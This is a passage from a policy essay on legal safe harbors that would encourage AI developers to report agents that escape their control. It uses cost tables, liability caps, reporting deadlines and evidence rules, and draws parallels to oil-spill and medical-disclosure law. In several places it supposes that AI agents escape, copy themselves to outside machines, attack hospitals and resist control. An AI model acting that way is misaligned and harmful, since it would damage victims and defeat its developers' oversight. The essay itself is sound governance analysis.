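The first regime offers no protection. The second waives the fine if the developer reports the escape but doesn't reduce the compensation it owes. The third also waives the fine, and it caps compensation at $450 million. A developer that doesn't report loses the cap, as under the oil-spill law.

| | No protection | Fine forgiven, full compensation | Liability cap lost by silence |
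|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reporting | $1.2 billion | $1 billion | $450 million |
| Expected cost of hiding | $710 million | $710 million | $710 million |
| Cheaper choice | Hide | Hide | Report |
| What victims receive from the developer | 30 percent chance of $1.5 billion | 30 percent chance of $1.5 billion | $450 million |
| Who bears the rest | Victims, if nobody discovers the escape | Victims, if nobody discovers the escape | Victims or a fund, for $550 million |

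Forgiving the fine isn't enough here because the damages are five times as large. With these numbers, it changes the developer's decision only when damages are between about $109 million and $473 million. The federal Super Intelligence Force's November recommendation also concerned regulators' penalties, so it would have the same limitation. (Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes that relief as being for AI companies that report, a condition that other accounts do not mention.)

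The cap gives the hospitals $450 million, which leaves them $550 million short. If the developer had stayed silent, they could also have expected $450 million on average, so they are no worse off by that measure, and they learn what happened. Victims of a larger disaster would fare much worse under the cap. If the damages were $10 billion, victims of a hidden escape could expect $4.5 billion on average, provided the developer could pay, but the cap would still give them only $450 million.

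A sliding limit would cost victims less. The developer could pay all damages up to $473 million and 45 percent of anything above that. For the billion-dollar escape, it would then owe $710 million, the same as the expected cost of hiding. A slightly lower percentage would make reporting cheaper. Others would bear the remaining $290 million or so.

Unless the law creates a fund, the hospitals and their insurers would bear the losses the developer doesn't pay. If one escape of this size happened every five years, a fund would need about $58 million a year with the sliding limit and $110 million with the flat cap. A levy on all large developers could pay for it, much as the oil industry has financed the fund for oil spills. Careful companies would then pay for careless ones, but otherwise taxpayers or the hospitals would have to pay.

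Critics would object that protection rewards carelessness, and they would be right about the flat cap. Suppose a $20 million precaution lowers the chance of the escape from 5 percent to 1 percent. Without protection, it saves the developer an expected 0.04 × $710 million, or $28.4 million, so the developer buys it. Under the flat cap, it saves only $18 million, so the developer doesn't. The sliding limit keeps the saving at about $28.4 million, so the developer still buys it. Both savings are less than the $40 million of expected harm that the precaution prevents.

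Ramakrishnan's extra damages could make a cap unnecessary for this escape. If a developer that stayed silent owed triple damages, hiding the escape would cost it $1.16 billion on average. Reporting would cost $1 billion with the fine forgiven, so the developer would report and the hospitals would receive full compensation. Triple damages and a forgiven fine would keep reporting cheaper than hiding for damages up to about $2.6 billion. Above that, the developer would again stay silent unless reporting also reduced the damages it owed.

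A cap also helps when damages could bankrupt the developer. Ramakrishnan worries that a company facing a ruinous judgment may take new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, such as racing to build a more powerful model. A company that can report an escape and stay in business has less reason to take those risks.

All of these discounts and penalties address concealment. Extra damages also give developers a reason to look for escapes if the damages apply to those that made no reasonable search.

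### Does disclosure invite lawsuits?

Hospitals have long feared that telling patients about errors would bring more lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began to disclose errors and offer compensation when it judged the care unreasonable, while continuing to defend care it thought was sound. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) examines liability claims against the health system from 1995 to 2007.

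The average monthly rate of new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and the rate of lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The median time to settle a claim dropped from 1.36 years to 0.95, and average spending on liability fell by more than half. The study had no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims may have been falling throughout Michigan in the later years, so the program may not explain the whole decline. Still, disclosure did not lead to the increase in lawsuits that hospitals had feared.

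*"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) reports a less encouraging result. Most American states have laws that keep a doctor's apology out of evidence in a malpractice trial. The study used a national insurer's records to examine eight years of claims against 90 percent of the country's doctors in one specialty. Apology laws made lawsuits more likely and raised the average payment for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, but had no substantial effect for surgeons. A plausible explanation is that patients often notice a surgical error themselves but may first learn of a missed diagnosis from the doctor's apology.

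A hospital attacked by an escaped agent is more like the patient with the missed diagnosis. Even if the developer's report can't be used as evidence in court, the hospital learns from it whom to sue. The developer could therefore be worse off for having reported, unless the safe harbor also reduces what the developer pays.

A safe harbor could follow Michigan's program and require the developer to offer compensation soon after disclosure, say within 60 days of its notice. That could save both sides years of legal fees. The savings would probably be smaller than Michigan's, because patients there already knew which hospital had treated them, and some would have sued even without disclosure.

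### The deadline and the first notice

Hoefer points out that an incident has at least three separate dates, those of the event, its detection and the notice to those affected. A short reporting deadline that started with the event would have passed before developers noticed most of the 2026 escapes. But a deadline that starts only at detection would also protect companies that never look for escapes.

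The deadline could instead start when any employee or contractor has reason to suspect an escape, as EPA's does for environmental violations. That would address concealment. To address the failure to look, the law could also require developers to review their agents' records at fixed intervals, perhaps every 30 days. A developer that skipped a review would lose protection for whatever that review would probably have found. A developer that did the reviews and honestly missed an escape would keep its protection.

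If the deadline is all-or-nothing, a developer that misses it by a day has nothing left to gain by reporting. Protection could shrink gradually instead. If the $450 million cap in the example rose by $10 million for each late day, reporting would remain cheaper than hiding for almost 26 days.

The first notice can be short, as OpenAI's first warning to Australia about the Medicare breach could have been. It might list which computers the agent reached and when, which passwords it took, whether it might still be running and whom to call. It would leave out the cause. Filing the notice would preserve the developer's protection while the investigation continued, as a marker does in a cartel case.

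A proposal called SAFE, which more than 120 organizations support, divides reporting into stages. According to TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, from an AI company, developers would follow this schedule:

- notify the affected organization immediately;
- notify exposed customers within 72 hours;
- file a confidential report within four business days;
- publish preliminary findings within 30 days;
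- report on repairs within 90 days.

SAFE offers no legal safe harbor, and TinyFish doubts that companies will report candidly without one.

The later stages depend on records. SAFE lists nine categories of evidence to preserve after an incident, including prompts, the tools an agent used, its permissions and any human approvals. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines* warns that such a list also determines which incidents authorities can recognize. An agent that escaped by a route nobody thought to log might leave none of the listed evidence, so developers should also preserve raw network records. Preserved records are also the best remedy for escapes that a developer looked for and missed, since a later review with better tools can still find them.

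Early reports will contain mistakes. A developer that promptly corrects an honest error should keep its protection, but one that knowingly understates how many computers its agents reached should lose it. Otherwise a developer could report only a fraction of an escape's true size, as BP did with its oil spill, and still be protected.

### Help with containment

A developer that has reached its liability cap owes nothing for further damage, so it no longer has a financial reason to limit the harm. A safe harbor should therefore require the developer to keep helping those affected. The federal government has already asked for such help informally. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes Jay Clayton of the Super Intelligence Force as saying that officials told Anthropic to assist the affected organizations and "patch their systems".

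Outsiders usually can't replace that help. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) argues that, without significant regulation, only developers are likely to stop an AI system that actively resists control before the incident passes its first containment threshold. Developers know how the model behaves and can stop copies running on their own machines, while victims know their own servers.

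The safe harbor also has to cover the costs that a warning causes. In the earlier example of a model that had copied itself to outside machines, a public warning would have made the developer liable for $15 billion of disruption at cloud providers, while a secret search had an expected cost of $10 billion. If the law limited the developer's liability for shutdowns after a timely warning to less than $10 billion, warning would cost the developer less than searching in secret. That would remove a reason to hide the escape on the first day, when a warning can prevent the most harm. A fund would have to cover the cloud providers' remaining losses, because otherwise the providers might be slow to shut anything down.

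### Excluded conduct and repeat escapes

No safe harbor should protect a company that deliberately released an agent to attack somebody, deleted its logs or lied in its report. Developers that were merely careless are a harder case. Excluding them would remove the reward for reporting from those with the most to hide, but protecting them looks like the bargain that Brundage and colleagues warn against.

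A vague exclusion can undo the protection. In the billion-dollar example, a developer that reports but fails to qualify for the cap owes $1.2 billion instead of $450 million. It will hide the escape if it thinks its chance of losing the cap is above about 35 percent. Lawyers could argue for years about whether OpenAI's decision to continue its evaluation after the June alert was reckless or merely careless.

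Exclusions from the safe harbor should depend on facts that are easy to check, such as whether the developer switched off legally required monitoring or let a test continue after suspecting an escape. A developer guilty only of ordinary carelessness would keep its protection, so it would still have a reason to report. It would have to repay whatever it saved by skipping a required precaution, as companies do under EPA's policy, so that it didn't profit from its carelessness.

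Repeat escapes need a similar compromise. A limit like EPA's would give a developer a reason to hide its second escape, but protecting any number of reports would let it keep reporting the same failure without fixing it. GovAI recommends that developers make plans to fix failures and that authorities check whether developers carry them out. Protection could depend on those plans, so that a developer would be protected again if an agent got out by a new route but would pay in full if it got out through a gap the developer had promised to close by then.

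### Who reads the report, and whether a court can

The first notice should go directly to the affected organization so it can change its passwords that day. The full report should go to a body that investigates but can't fine anyone. That body could give the developer a dated receipt, as NASA does for pilots, and the developer could show it to any regulator that later proposed a fine. The receipt would matter most to a company that knows about an escape and fears government fines more than lawsuits from victims.

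Deciding what a court may see is harder. As Hoefer observes, a candid report may set out what failed, what engineers knew at the time and which safeguards fell short. These details help other developers prevent the next escape, but they would help a plaintiff or prosecutor just as much. If courts could read the whole report, lawyers would tell investigators to write less, as they do after data breaches.

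A reasonable compromise would keep the developer's analysis of the cause out of court but let victims use the first notice and all the underlying logs. This would address the incentive not to investigate and, to some extent, the incentive to conceal. The protection should cover only documents that the developer wrote for the report, or companies would shield damaging memos by labeling them as part of a report.

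Such a rule would deprive victims of some evidence, but the loss would matter mainly in negligence cases, as with official accident reports in aviation. Even then, the hospital would have the notice and the logs, which is more evidence than it would have if the developer had said nothing.

### Near misses and trivial reports

GovAI wants to make reporting near misses mandatory. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, argues in its *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) that voluntary channels are generally better for near misses and other warning signs. It notes that not every anomaly or false alarm deserves a formal report.

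The Forum's members would benefit from lighter duties, but its point about volume is fair for companies with billions of runs to review. If one run in ten million produced a near miss, every billion runs would produce 100. An authority could handle that many in a quarterly list with a few lines on each, but it could not investigate each one separately.

Reports of near misses are also the easiest to protect. Near misses have no victims, so an authority can promise not to fine the developer and to keep its name confidential without depriving anyone of compensation. A voluntary system would still miss events that developers preferred not to look for. Requiring a quarterly list of near misses, and occasionally checking the underlying records, would give developers a reason to look for them.

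Protection also has to be limited to what the report describes. Otherwise a developer could file a vague notice about every test and claim protection if something serious was discovered later.

### When hidden escapes are hard to detect

All of these terms depend on a real chance that a hidden escape will be discovered. If that chance were 10 percent instead of 30 percent, hiding the billion-dollar escape would cost $370 million on average, and the developer would hide it even with the $450 million cap. If the chance were 50 percent, hiding would cost $1.05 billion. Forgiving the fine alone would then make reporting cheaper than hiding, so lawmakers could encourage reporting while leaving the hospitals entitled to full compensation.

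GovAI's proposal to trace agents more reliably would help, for instance by having agents identify themselves to the websites they visit, but an escaped agent might not comply. Brundage and colleagues note that small actions, such as carrying a model's weights out of a data center on a USB stick, can have large consequences and leave little evidence. They suggest paying whistleblowers and giving auditors inside companies roughly the same access as employees. These auditors could check a random sample of test runs without waiting for a report from the developer.

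In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) conclude from the Hugging Face break-in that the law needs better requirements for sharing information. Such requirements would not cover escapes that a developer never looked for.

Ramakrishnan does not think even the extra damages he proposes can replace regulation before harm occurs. The numbers support him when an escape is unlikely to be discovered or damages exceed what the developer owns, but less so when forgiving a fine is enough to make a developer report.

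Regulation in advance also has weaknesses. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a framework under which a federal center would have to evaluate powerful models before release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on the center's staff and tools. The Institute treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor, as the framework's backstop. A safe harbor that a developer loses by failing to report an incident is not a blanket one and could fit into such a framework. But several of the 2026 escapes happened during internal testing, so an evaluation just before release would come too late to prevent them. Inspectors would need access to the test records during testing.
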